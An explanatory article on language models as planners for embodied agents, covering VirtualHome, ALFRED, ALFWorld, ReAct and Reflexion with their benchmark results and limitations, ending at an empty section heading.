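# Language models as planners for household robots, game characters and indoor navigation

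## How a language model controls a body

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and changes an environment through a body inside it. The body can be a robot in a kitchen, a simulated robot in a simulated kitchen, a Minecraft character, or a camera that moves through a scanned building. Since 2022, researchers have used large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, to decide what such a body should do. Most tests run in a simulator, software that computes how the environment changes when the agent acts. The test's designers choose what the agent sees and how much each command accomplishes. The success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent reaches its goal, depends on those choices as well as on the model.

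### The loop

A person gives the agent an instruction, such as "put the apple in the fridge". The agent receives an observation, which may be a camera image, a text description of the room or a list of nearby objects, and chooses an action. The action may or may not change the environment, and the agent then receives a new observation. This repeats until the agent completes the task or runs out of steps.

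Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EMBODIEDBENCH*, a benchmark for models that take both images and text, write the loop as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action:

π(aₜ | L, hₜ), where hₜ = (a₀, I₁, …, aₜ₋₁, Iₜ)

L is the instruction, aₜ is the action at step t and Iₜ is the image at step t. The history hₜ contains all earlier actions and all images up to step t. The policy needs this history because a single image may not show what is inside the fridge or whether the agent has already searched the drawer. The agent scores 1 if it reaches a state that satisfies L and 0 otherwise, so an agent that carries the apple to the fridge but drops it outside scores the same as one that never moves.

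In practice the model gets less than the full history. Yang and colleagues usually gave the models they tested only the current image and a text record of past actions and their results, because those models handled several past images badly.

A closed-loop agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next, while an open-loop agent writes out all its actions at the start, using only the instruction and the first observation.

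### Planner and controller

The planner decides what to do next, and in these systems it is usually the language model. The controller turns that decision into movement. It might be a trained grasping routine on a real robot or, in a simulator, a few lines of code that make an apple appear in the robot's hand.

The two meet at the list of commands the planner may use. A skill, or high-level action, is a named command such as "open the fridge", which other software turns into movements. A low-level action is a single movement command. Here is the apple task at both levels:

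| Skill | Low-level actions it might stand for |
|---|---|
| Find the fridge | Rotate right 90°; move forward 0.25 m, eight times |
| Open the fridge | Move the gripper to the handle; close it; pull back in an arc; let go |
| Find the apple | Rotate left 90°; tilt the camera down 30°; move forward 0.25 m, five times |
| Pick up the apple | Lower the gripper 10 cm; close it; raise it 10 cm |
| Find the fridge | Rotate right 180°; move forward 0.25 m, five times |
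| Put down the apple | Move the gripper over a shelf; open it |
| Close the fridge | Push the door until it stops |

Whether a planner only names skills or controls the arm directly, it must get the order of steps right. For example, a one-armed robot has to open the fridge before it picks up the apple. A planner that controls the arm directly must also specify each movement. Yang and colleagues encode one arm command as seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for whether the gripper is open. A planner that only names skills never has to produce these numbers, so its success rate is little evidence of whether it could.

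The division between planner and controller has become less clear. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen frontier models that chose every movement themselves, using images from a single camera and only primitive movement commands. On 100-episode samples from six benchmarks of navigation and question answering, the best agents beat published scores and came close to or outperformed the study's human tester. These agents had to move and look around, which is much easier to command than grasping an object.

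### Plans, single skills and programs

Asking the model for the whole plan at once takes the least computation. The model reads the instruction, perhaps with a description of the room, and writes all seven steps in one call. If the apple turns out to be in a closed drawer, the third step fails and the plan does not change.

A model that chooses one skill at a time can respond to the result of each step. Before every step, the harness (the software around the model) sends it the instruction, the record so far and the latest observation. The record keeps growing, so each call needs more input than the last. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reflexion, a method that picks actions step by step and reviews its own failures, averaged 30 calls to the model and about 392,000 input tokens (word fragments) per household task. As a compromise, some systems, such as the agent in EmbodiedBench,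 write several actions at a time and plan again from the latest state when one fails.

The model can also write a program. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, gave OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, a few instructions paired with Python solutions, along with functions that detect objects and move a robot. Codex then wrote new programs for new instructions. For the apple, a program in this style might read:

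```python
if not is_open("fridge"):
    open_door("fridge")
while not holding("apple"):
    reach_for("apple")
place("apple", inside="fridge")
```

The program checks the door, where a fixed plan would have to assume, and it retries the grasp without another call to the model. (It will also retry forever if the apple has rolled under the table.)

Liang and colleagues illustrate the advantage of having the model write code with an instruction to move a coke can a bit to the right. A planner that outputs skill names can write "move a bit right" as a step, but the step works only if somebody has already built that skill. The program their model writes reads the gripper's position, adds ten centimetres to one coordinate and moves the gripper there.

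Code as Policies tested programs written by a language model on a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls, with 50 trials per task. On multi-step tasks with familiar instructions and objects, the programs succeeded 97% of the time, against 86% for a language model that planned in ordinary sentences. When both the instructions and the objects were new, the programs succeeded 80% of the time and the sentence planner 64%. CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, fell from 79% on the familiar tasks to zero on the new ones. The programs could also attempt tasks that the sentence planner could not express, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line.

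The generated programs worked partly because Liang and colleagues supplied functions for perception and control. One function returned an object's position from its name, and another picked the object up and placed it. As Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the programs can do only what these functions allow. Later systems, including the Minecraft agent Voyager, have built on the same idea. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes successors that compile the generated program into a controller and correct it while it runs.

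### What text can teach about chores

Recipes, cleaning instructions, game guides and stories describe what people do and in what order. A model trained on them should therefore produce a sensible sequence of steps for making coffee, and should tell a robot to look for milk in the fridge before the wardrobe, without any robot data. This was an attractive idea in 2022 because robot data is hard to collect, as CLIPort's 30,000 demonstrations suggest.

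In one *TESS* experiment, an agent had to find the objects for a task in an apartment it could see only in part. It needed 66.6 steps on average when it explored at random and 19.9 when a GPT model chose where to look next.

Text also leaves out details that a robot needs, because writers skip what every reader takes for granted. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Embodied Agent Interface* that models told to serve a meal put the chicken directly on the table, because people say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate. Models also failed to make a seated character stand up before walking, and to open a closed container before taking something out of it.

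### The first test: VirtualHome in 2022

Wenlong Huang and colleagues tried the idea in January 2022, in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* ("zero-shot" means without extra training for the task). They used VirtualHome, a simulator in which a character in a furnished apartment follows commands from a fixed list, such as grab, open or switch on. They showed a model one example chore with its steps, then gave it the name of a new chore and let it write the steps.

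The plans read well, but most of them did not run. Asked how to apply lotion, a model might start with "Squeeze out a glob of lotion". A person could follow that, but VirtualHome only runs commands in a fixed format, an action from its list plus the objects the action applies to, so it can't run this sentence.

Huang and colleagues therefore mapped each step to an allowed action:

1. The planning model proposed several versions of the next step.
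2. A smaller language model turned each version into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for every action VirtualHome allows.
3. The method scored the matches on how close the vectors were and how probable the planning model had rated the wording, and kept the best.
4. That allowed action went back into the prompt in place of the original wording, so the next step continued from something the simulator could do.

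The method translated an instruction to squeeze out a glob of lotion into "Pour lotion into right hand". It also used the known chore most similar to the new one as its worked example.

A plan was executable if the simulator could run every step, and correct if human readers thought its steps would complete the chore.

| Source of the plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), own wording | 8% | 78% |
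| GPT-3, mapped to allowed actions | 73% | 66% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters), own wording | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, mapped to allowed actions | 79% | 55% |
| Human-written VirtualHome programs | 100% | 70% |

Mapping each step to the nearest allowed action made plans far more executable but somewhat less correct, since the nearest action may mean something slightly different. Readers judged only 70% of the human-written programs correct, probably because VirtualHome's small vocabulary makes any plan look incomplete, so GPT-3's 66% is closer to the achievable maximum than it seems. Neither measure shows that the chore got done, because the readers judged only text and a character can execute "walk to bathroom" without brushing its teeth.

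### VirtualHome since then

Later studies check the outcome of each plan in the simulator. Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 338 VirtualHome tasks, giving them the starting state for each task. GPT-4o's plans ran to the end on 81% of tasks and reached the goal on 72%. The figures for the older GPT-3.5-turbo were 41% and 25%. GPT-4o's most common error was leaving out steps, which it did in 15% of its plans.

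Small models also lose points for malformed answers. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on the same tasks. The model reached the goal in 14% of them when it gave its single most likely answer, and in 33% when the researchers sampled five answers, discarded the malformed ones and took the most common of the rest.

In October 2026 the TESS paper re-ran the 2022 method with models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which are more than a year old, and had them reason in text before planning. The method succeeded on 75.5% of ordinary tasks and 46.0% of a harder set that involved more objects. But it received the complete scene graph, a record of every object in the apartment with its state and location. This is privileged state, exact information from inside the simulator that a real robot would have to discover. ReAct, a method in which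 the same models chose one action at a time from what the character could currently see, scored 55.2% and 21.7%. The two methods differed in the information they received as well as in how they planned, so these results don't show that whole plans beat the closed loop. TESS's own method received information about only part of the apartment and scored 85.1% and 71.4%. It used the model to interpret the goal and guide exploration, then left the order of actions to a conventional search algorithm.

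Camera images add another difficulty. In *CausGround* (2026), the planner saw three rendered pictures at each step and was told whether its last action had worked, but not the reason for any failure. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, solved 60% of short tasks (3–6 actions), 28% of medium ones (7–10) and 12% of long ones (11–22). Each group had 25 tasks, so the model solved three of the long ones.

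### How errors add up

An agent should succeed less often on longer tasks, even if the model is equally good at every step. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is then pⁿ. For a 15-step task, this is about 46% if the agent is 95% reliable at each step, and about 86% if it is 99% reliable. A 90% chance of completing the same task would require about 99.3% reliability at each step.

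The Qwen results roughly fit this. The tasks averaged 4.3, 8.1 and 13.3 actions, so success rates of 60%, 28% and 12% correspond to per-step success rates of 89%, 85% and 85%. Task length therefore accounts for most of the drop.

An agent that can recover from failures is much more likely to finish a long task. If an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps notices each failure and retries once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of completing 15 steps rises from 46% to about 96%. This assumes that the first attempt does no harm, which isn't true when a robot drops a glass. The assumption does hold in the version of VirtualHome that *PlanU* (2025) used, where opening an appliance fails half the time but a failed attempt changes nothing. An agent there can keep trying to open the microwave, and the chance that the door is still shut after five tries is about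 3%.

Language models seem to plan better when they can see the result of each action before choosing the next. *CausGround* compared one-shot planning with step-by-step planning on RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. Average success across three Qwen models was 26.9% for one-shot planning and 43.0% for step-by-step planning. The gap is approximate because the researchers excluded some test cases separately for each method.

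The retry calculation assumed that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. One *CausGround* planner picked out the right chair, then repeatedly ordered the character to sit without first having it walk over, so every attempt failed for the same reason. An error can also make later steps fail. If a plan leaves out walking to the fridge, opening it will fail, and so will everything after that.

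Assuming that steps fail independently can also make the estimate too low. Suppose an agent is perfect on half its tasks and 90% reliable per step on the others. Its average reliability is 95% per step, which under independence gives a 46% chance of completing a 15-step task. It would actually complete about 60% of such tasks, because its mistakes are concentrated in the half it handles badly.

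## ALFRED: following household instructions in a simulated home

The first VirtualHome planners worked from text alone. In ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks, the agent receives a human-written instruction and colour images from its own camera. It has to find each object, walk to it and mark it in the image before it can pick it up. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark with a baseline model that completed 0.4% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. People completed 91%.

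### Rooms, tasks and instructions

ALFRED runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator with 120 furnished rooms, thirty each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. Every task takes place in one room. In the simplest of the seven task types, the agent moves an object to a new place. In three others, it moves two objects of the same kind, puts one object in another and moves both, or examines an object under a lamp. In the remaining three, it cleans, heats or chills an object before putting it somewhere.

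Shridhar and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a conventional search program. They described each room in PDDL, a formal language for states, actions and goals, and the program searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. It had the location of every object, including those in closed drawers. For each of 2,685 combinations of task, objects and room, it produced three demonstrations with different random starting positions, 8,055 in total, averaging 50 actions each.

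Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then watched videos of the demonstrations. For each video, a worker wrote a directive, which consisted of a sentence stating the goal and an instruction for each segment. At least three people described every demonstration, and others checked their descriptions. This produced 25,743 directives.

Of these directives, 21,023 are for training. The test set has 1,533 directives in rooms that also appear in training ("seen") and 1,529 in rooms that do not ("unseen"). The unseen score better indicates how an agent would do in an unfamiliar home, although it is based on only eight rooms.

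The ALFRED leaderboard rules allow an agent to use only images and language at test time. The agent may not read depth, object outlines or object locations from the simulator, which rules out the complete scene graph that some VirtualHome planners received. Developers may use all of this information in training.

### One task from instruction to action

One worker summarised a demonstration as "Place a slice of cooked potato onto the counter." Here are that worker's step-by-step instructions, slightly shortened, with the kind of actions that carry them out:

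| Instruction | Actions |
|---|---|
| Turn right, move to the table | RotateRight, then MoveAhead several times |
| Pick up the knife | Pickup, marking the knife |
| Slice the potato | Slice, marking the potato |
| Move to the counter and put the knife down | Turns and moves; Put, marking the counter |
| Return to the table and pick up a slice | Turns and moves; Pickup, marking one slice |
| Go to the microwave, cook the slice, take it out | Turns and moves; Open, Put, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff, Open, Pickup, Close |
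| Move to the counter left of the bread and put the slice down | Turns and moves; Put, marking the counter |
| (Nothing left to do) | Stop |

The agent has to put the knife down because it can hold only one object at a time. The sequence contains thirteen interactions, and most of the other actions are movement. ALFRED has thirteen kinds of action: five for moving and looking, seven for handling objects, and Stop.

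To act on a knife, an agent has to locate it in the camera image, not just name it. The agent outputs a mask, an image the same size as its camera view that marks the pixels it predicts belong to the knife. The simulator compares this mask with the true outline of each object by intersection over union, the area that both shapes cover divided by the area that either covers. It then applies the action to the object with the highest score, so a rough mask can be enough. For example, a mask that covers half the knife and nothing else scores 0.5, and the simulator still selects the knife if no other object scores higher.

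### What the simulator does for the agent

Once the agent has marked the knife, the Pickup action in AI2-THOR puts it in the agent's hand if it is close enough. The agent doesn't have to position a gripper or plan a grasp. The knife stays in the hand until the agent puts it down, because the simulator doesn't let held objects slip or a full mug spill.

State changes are just as simple. Turning on the microwave marks everything inside as heated, however briefly it runs, and turning on the tap marks whatever is in the basin as clean. The Slice action replaces a potato with potato slices in one step.

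AI2-THOR also supports continuous movement, but ALFRED limits the agent to 25 cm steps and quarter turns. This regularity helps some of the best systems. The agent in *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) maps the room as it moves. It completed 61% of validation tasks in unseen rooms when its map cells were 25 cm wide, the length of one step, and 52–53% when they were about 31 cm or 21 cm wide. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to the match between cell width and step length. A real robot's movements would not line up with its map so neatly.

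Shridhar and colleagues nevertheless argued that ALFRED was closer to real life than its predecessors, mainly because its tasks are long and some actions cannot be undone. In Room-to-Room, an earlier benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through a building, a route takes about six moves with four options each, or roughly 4,000 possible sequences. Fifty steps with twelve options each give about 10⁵³, even before the agent chooses what to mark. (They report that an agent acting at random completed nothing.)

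Some navigation methods also explored several routes and backtracked from the bad ones. That fails in ALFRED because some actions can't be undone. An agent that slices the only apple in the kitchen, for example, can no longer deliver a whole one. The same problem blocks a common way of training agents, in which an expert shows the learner how to recover from its mistakes, because the expert can't restore the apple either.

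An ALFRED agent has to decide carefully before it cuts something, because cutting can't be undone. But irreversible mistakes in a real kitchen also come from clumsiness, and ALFRED removes almost all of those. An agent that tries to pick up a countertop or walks into a wall can usually try again. The main penalty is that ALFRED ends the attempt after more than ten failed actions or after 1,000 steps.

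### Two measures of success, and the first results

Task success is 1 if every object is in the right place and state at the end, and 0 otherwise. For the potato task, any heated slice on any countertop counts as success, and the agent doesn't have to follow the demonstrated route.

Goal-condition success gives partial credit. The potato task has four conditions:

1. A potato is in slices.
2. A slice is hot.
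3. A slice is on a countertop.
4. The slice on the countertop is a hot one.

An agent that slices the potato and carries a cold slice to the counter meets the first and third conditions, so it scores 50% on this measure and zero on task success. ALFRED tasks have 2.55 conditions on average.

Shridhar and colleagues also report each score weighted by path length. They multiply the score by L*/max(L*, L), where L* is the number of actions in the demonstration and L is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration has its score halved.

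The paper's baseline was a neural network trained to imitate the demonstrations, choosing an action and drawing a mask at each step. It completed 4.0% of test tasks in seen rooms and 0.4% in unseen rooms. The human success rate of 91% comes from five participants who each attempted 20 unseen-room tasks with a keyboard and mouse, under the same restrictions as the model. With only 100 attempts, the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower.

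The baseline's goal-condition success in unseen rooms was 7.0%, only slightly above the 6.6% scored both by a version that received no images and by one that received no language. The version without language met some conditions by handling familiar objects, whatever the instruction was. The version without images followed the written directions and had memorised where objects such as microwaves usually appear in the frame. Small amounts of partial credit in ALFRED are therefore weak evidence that an agent understood its task.

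The baseline did better on single subgoals, such as picking up an object, than on whole tasks. Shridhar and colleagues moved it through a demonstration to the start of a subgoal, then let it attempt that subgoal. In unseen rooms, its average score across kinds of subgoal was 46%, weighted by path length. It scored 89% at heating, since microwaves look much alike, but only 22% at walking to the right place. Tasks have about 7.5 subgoals, and 0.46 to the power of 7.5 is about 0.3%, close to the model's 0.4% on whole tasks. This calculation is rough because it ignores how often each kind of subgoal occurs.

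### LLM-Planner: a language model in charge of the subgoals

The baseline learned everything from instructions paired with demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022), in *LLM-Planner*, used GPT-3 to cut that cost. They took an existing ALFRED agent, HLSM, and replaced only its planner. HLSM was the work of Valts Blukis and colleagues, who won the 2021 ALFRED challenge. LLM-Planner works as follows:

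1. Song and colleagues picked 100 training examples that covered all seven task types. Each paired an instruction with its correct list of subgoals. This is less than 0.5% of the 21,023 available.
2. For each new task, BERT, a small language model, turns the instruction into a vector. The nine examples with the closest vectors go into GPT-3's prompt, so a request to cook a potato might bring up an example about cooking an egg.
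3. GPT-3 reads the allowed actions, the nine examples and the new instruction, and writes a list of subgoals, such as navigating to the potato, picking it up and navigating to the microwave.
4. HLSM's controller carries out the subgoals in order, using a map that HLSM builds from the camera images.
5. If an action fails or a subgoal takes too long, GPT-3 plans again. The new prompt lists the subgoals already completed and the objects that HLSM's detector has recognised so far. If the agent can't find a potato but has seen a fridge, GPT-3 may send it to look in the fridge.

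In a test on the 100 examples alone, 40.6% of GPT-3's plans matched the correct plan exactly when Song and colleagues gave it the most similar examples, compared with 17.5% when they chose the examples at random. ALFRED has only seven task types, so one of the nine closest examples probably already has the right structure, and GPT-3 mainly has to substitute the right objects.

The whole system gave these results on the test set:

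| Planner (all with HLSM's perception and navigation) | Paired examples | Instructions | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLSM's own planner | 21,023 | Goal only | 25.1% | 20.3% |
| LLM-Planner, no replanning | 100 | Goal only | 13.1% | 11.6% |
| LLM-Planner | 100 | Goal only | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| HLSM's own planner | 100 | Goal and steps | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| LLM-Planner, no replanning | 100 | Goal and steps | 17.9% | 15.8% |
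| LLM-Planner | 100 | Goal and steps | 18.2% | 16.4% |

GPT-3 could plan with 100 examples, which were essentially too few for HLSM's own planner. Replanning helped most when the agent was given only the goal, adding 1.8 points in unseen rooms.

The 0.5% figure covers only pairs of instructions and plans. HLSM's object detector, depth estimator and navigation had already learned from a large amount of simulator-generated data. That data required no human writing, so Song and colleagues did save on expensive human-written data, but GPT-3 relied on a system that was already well trained.

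HLSM's limits also affected GPT-3's results. On tasks that involved heating an object, 36% of GPT-3's initial plans for unseen validation rooms were exactly right, yet the agent completed only 1.8% of those tasks, mainly because HLSM's detector often failed to recognise the microwave. Across all task types, with step-by-step instructions and no replanning, 43% of plans matched the correct one and 14% of tasks succeeded, so at least two-thirds of the correct plans must have failed in execution.

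More examples did not help much either. When Song and colleagues gave LLM-Planner the full training set, its success rate in unseen validation rooms rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. HLSM's own planner reached 18.3% with the same data. The similar results from two very different planners suggest that the perception and navigation they shared were limiting both.

### From 0.4% to 61%

Progress on ALFRED was slow at first. The winners of the first ALFRED challenge, Van-Quang Nguyen and Takayuki Okatani, completed 4.5% of tasks in unseen rooms. Qian and colleagues list the test results of many later systems, from which these are a selection. All of these systems received step-by-step instructions:

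| System | Year | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 2019 | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| E.T. | 2021 | 38.4% | 8.6% |
| FILM | 2021 | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Prompter | 2022 | 51.2% | 45.3% |
| ThinkBot | 2023 | 62.7% | 57.8% |
| ESCAPE | 2026 | 65.1% | 60.8% |

E.T. went directly from words and images to actions, as the original baseline did, and its success rate fell by more than three-quarters in new rooms. FILM built a map of the room as it explored and searched the map for the objects it needed. It scored lower than E.T. in familiar rooms, but it did almost as well in new rooms as in familiar ones. Most of the leading systems since then have built maps.

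ESCAPE's 60.8%, from April 2026, is the highest unseen-room test score in a published paper as of early December 2026. The ALFRED leaderboard accepts submissions without a paper, so a higher score may exist. Given only the goal, ESCAPE completed 56.0% of tasks. Its lead over ThinkBot is larger when the score accounts for path length, with 46.8% against 26.9% in unseen rooms. People scored 85.8% on that measure.

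ESCAPE plans without a large language model. It uses FILM's method of reading instructions, in which small trained classifiers identify the type of task and the objects involved, and software fills in a fixed template for that type. This works because ALFRED has only seven types of task, but it would not work for a new type. ESCAPE adds better perception and movement. When Qian and colleagues stopped it from carrying its map over from one step to the next, its success rate in unseen validation rooms fell from 61.3% to 27.2%. Giving it perfect object outlines from the simulator added only 2.6 points, so its own outlines were already nearly good enough.

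Language models have contributed only modestly to some other strong systems. In *RePlan-Bot*, Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check and correct the plans of a conventional planner, for example so that the robot opens a cabinet before reaching for the sponge inside. The system completed 47.6% of tasks in unseen rooms, compared with 44.7% without the language model's corrections and 45.2% without a small vision model that corrected individual movements.

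Planning matters more as controllers improve, though. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) classified the failures of FLARE, a recent system with a language-model planner, in seen validation rooms. Bad plans caused 39% of failures on tasks whose correct plan had at most seven steps, and 69% on longer ones. On long tasks, the main bottleneck was now planning rather than detecting objects, such as the microwaves missed in LLM-Planner's runs.

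Zhai and colleagues' system, AtomTree, gives DeepSeek-V3 the object the agent is holding, the objects it can see, the objects it has seen before and a record of its actions and their results. The model either breaks the current goal into smaller ones or issues an action. If an action fails, the model returns to the larger goal and plans again. With only the goal instruction and no labelled training examples, AtomTree completed 41.2% of test tasks in unseen rooms, compared with 13.4% for LLM-Planner.

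That comparison flatters the planning method somewhat, because AtomTree also has a newer language model and a different controller. Its planner can issue "heat" as a single command, for example, and leave the microwave door to the software. A fairer test is to keep all of this fixed and remove parts of the method. Here are the results in unseen validation rooms:

| Version of AtomTree | Success |
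|---|---|
| One action at a time, with no subgoals or memory | 14.0% |
| Adding subgoals | 24.7% |
| Adding a memory of objects and past actions | 40.2% |
| Adding replanning after failures | 42.4% |

The first version was already a closed loop, but it performed badly, partly because the current image doesn't always show what the agent has done. For example, a model that has just washed a lettuce, and whose next subgoal is to put the washed lettuce in the fridge, may wash it again. The memory fixes this with a few lines of text.

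Newer models have also attempted ALFRED tasks, in some cases under easier conditions than the leaderboard's. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included them in a set of 157 planning tasks from several sources, and the models used whatever commands and observations each source supplied. OpenAI's Astra completed 80% of the set, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 70% and Anthropic's Fable 64%. Only eight tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those came from VirtualHome, where the agent reads symbols instead of interpreting images. The overall scores do not measure how the models would do on ALFRED's own test.

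## ALFWorld and EmbodiedBench: the same chores with seeing and moving made easier

On ALFRED, LLM-Planner often had the right plan but failed because its detector missed the microwave. Researchers who mainly wanted to study planning have built versions of the same chores in which the agent doesn't have to recognise objects or steer towards them. ALFWorld describes the room in text. EB-ALFRED, one of the four environments in EmbodiedBench, keeps the camera but gives the model a menu of skills such as "find an apple". Scores are much higher on both than on ALFRED, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did no worse on EB-ALFRED without camera images.

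### ALFWorld: the chores as a text game

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses TextWorld, an engine for text adventure games, to turn PDDL descriptions of ALFRED's rooms into playable text versions of its tasks. It keeps six of the seven task types and omits anything that involves slicing an object or carrying one object inside another. That leaves 3,553 tasks for training, 140 for testing in familiar rooms and 134 for testing in unfamiliar ones.

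The agent plays by typing commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its ALFWorld agent ten of them: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. A game opens with a list of the places in the room that can hold things, then the goal. Here is an invented game in which the goal is to put a hot potato on the dining table:

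| Command | The game's reply |
|---|---|
| go to fridge 1 | The fridge 1 is closed. |
| open fridge 1 | You open the fridge 1. In it, you see an egg 1 and a lettuce 1. |
| go to countertop 1 | On the countertop 1, you see a knife 1, a mug 2 and a potato 1. |
| take potato 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the potato 1 from the countertop 1. |
| heat potato 1 with microwave 1 | Nothing happens. |
| go to microwave 1 | The microwave 1 is closed. |
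| heat potato 1 with microwave 1 | You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1. |
| go to diningtable 1 | On the diningtable 1, you see a plate 1. |
| put potato 1 on diningtable 1 | You put the potato 1 on the diningtable 1. |

The first attempt at heating fails because the agent is still standing at the countertop. The game returns "Nothing happens" for any failed command, so the agent has to work out the reason itself.

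An ALFRED agent would need far more actions for the same chore and would have to recognise the potato in an image, whereas ALFWorld prints "potato 1". The text game also ignores object size, so a large pot fits in the microwave.

The ALFWorld agent still has to guess where a potato might be, search those places in a sensible order, remember what it is holding, and heat the potato before delivering it. Success in the game is decent evidence that a model can do these things.

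Shridhar and colleagues measured how much the text version hides. They trained an agent, BUTLER, to imitate an expert in the text game, and then moved it to the AI2-THOR simulator. There, an object detector turned each camera image into the kind of sentence the game would print, and a path-finding program with a ready-made map of the room carried out "go to" commands. These are BUTLER's success rates:

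| Test | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| Simulator, with perfect object recognition and teleporting | 37% | 26% |
| Simulator, with the detector and path-finder | 19% | 10% |
| Same, with goals in people's own words | 8% | 3% |

In unfamiliar rooms, BUTLER's score fell nine points when it entered the simulator, even with every object recognised and no walking required. This was partly because objects there have to fit where the agent puts them. Real perception and movement lowered the score by another sixteen points. ALFWorld also simplifies the task by writing its goals from templates, and the last row shows that BUTLER did badly with the verbs and nouns that people actually used.

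Training in text was still useful. Shridhar and colleagues also trained a version of BUTLER entirely in the simulator. When both versions had perfect recognition and could teleport, the text-trained agent completed 34% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 23% for the simulator-trained one. Training in text was also about seven times faster.

### ReAct: reasoning between actions

BUTLER learned from about 100,000 expert games for each task type. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used Google's PaLM, which had never trained on the game, and put two complete example games in its prompt.

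An ordinary agent chooses its next action from a set A, here the game's commands. A ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. If it writes something from L, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, nothing happens in the game. The thought just joins the record that the model reads before its next choice:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

In the potato game, PaLM might begin by writing that it has to find a potato, heat it and put it on the table, and that potatoes are usually in fridges or on countertops. After using the microwave, it might write that the potato is now hot and should go to the dining table next. PaLM chose when to write these thoughts. They help because its next command depends on the preceding text, which then includes the current subgoal.

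A person wrote the thoughts in the example games. Yao and colleagues prepared three examples for each task type and used every ordered pair of them, which made six prompts. They compared ReAct with an agent that saw the same examples without the thoughts, on the 134 games in unfamiliar rooms:

| Method | Average of six prompts | Best of six |
|---|---|---|
| Acting only | – | 45% |
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |
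| ReAct, with thoughts limited to the current state and what remains to do | 48% | 53% |

BUTLER's best result was 37%. Without thoughts, PaLM lost track of the game, and in one run it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one. The restricted thoughts in the last row helped less. Yao and colleagues found that agents using them often misjudged whether a subgoal was finished or did not know where to look for an object.

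The worst ReAct prompt scored 48% and the best 71%, although the prompts differed only in which two examples they contained and in what order. Some of the gap is chance, since 134 games is a small test, but probably not all of it.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) went further and found that ReAct succeeded on ALFWorld because its examples closely resembled the task, not because it mixed reasoning with action. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance. ALFWorld is especially prone to this problem because it has six task types, and each ReAct prompt contained two solved games of the type the agent was about to play. PaLM could therefore largely copy the procedure and change the objects.

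The criticism doesn't fully explain Yao and colleagues' results, because the acting-only agent was given equally similar examples and did worse. The thoughts did help PaLM, but they may have done so by spelling out the steps for that type of chore. If so, they would help less on chores that no example covers.

### Reflexion: trying again with notes

A ReAct agent that fails a game learns nothing from it. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, let the agent play the same game again with notes on what went wrong:

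1. The agent, GPT-3 with ReAct prompts, plays the game.
2. A simple rule stops it if it takes more than 30 actions, or if it repeats an action and gets the same reply more than three times.
3. The model reads the record of the failed game and writes a short note, such as "I tried to heat the potato before walking to the microwave."
4. The game resets, and the agent plays again with its three most recent notes in the prompt.

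Over 12 trials, the agent solved 130 of the 134 games. Shinn and colleagues also ran an agent that got the same resets but wrote no notes. It stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished 22 points behind Reflexion. In many of the failures that notes fixed, the agent had acted as if it were holding something it had never picked up.

Much of this result depends on the reset, which puts every object back where it was. An agent that searched six cabinets in vain can therefore start its next attempt with the seventh. Shinn and colleagues name this kind of search as one of the two main ways that the notes help. A household robot would sometimes get a similar benefit, since cabinets don't move between attempts, but it can't undo a mistake such as dropping an egg. The figure of 130 counts a game as solved if any one of the 12 trials succeeded, so it isn't comparable with ReAct's 71% for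 single attempts.

### ALFWorld with newer models

The TESS paper of October 2026, by Xu and colleagues, reran several of these methods with the GPT-4.1 models it had used on VirtualHome. In unfamiliar rooms, ReAct now solved 80.6% of games, Reflexion solved 72.4%, and three other published methods solved between 80% and 92%. TESS solved 98.5%, or 132 of the 134 games.

ReAct's score rose from an average of 57% with PaLM to 81% with a much better model and the same idea. Reflexion's score is far below its original 97%, probably because the original allowed so many attempts. TESS is only two games short of a perfect score, so we can't learn much more about the best methods from ALFWorld.

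### Leaving the plan to a search algorithm

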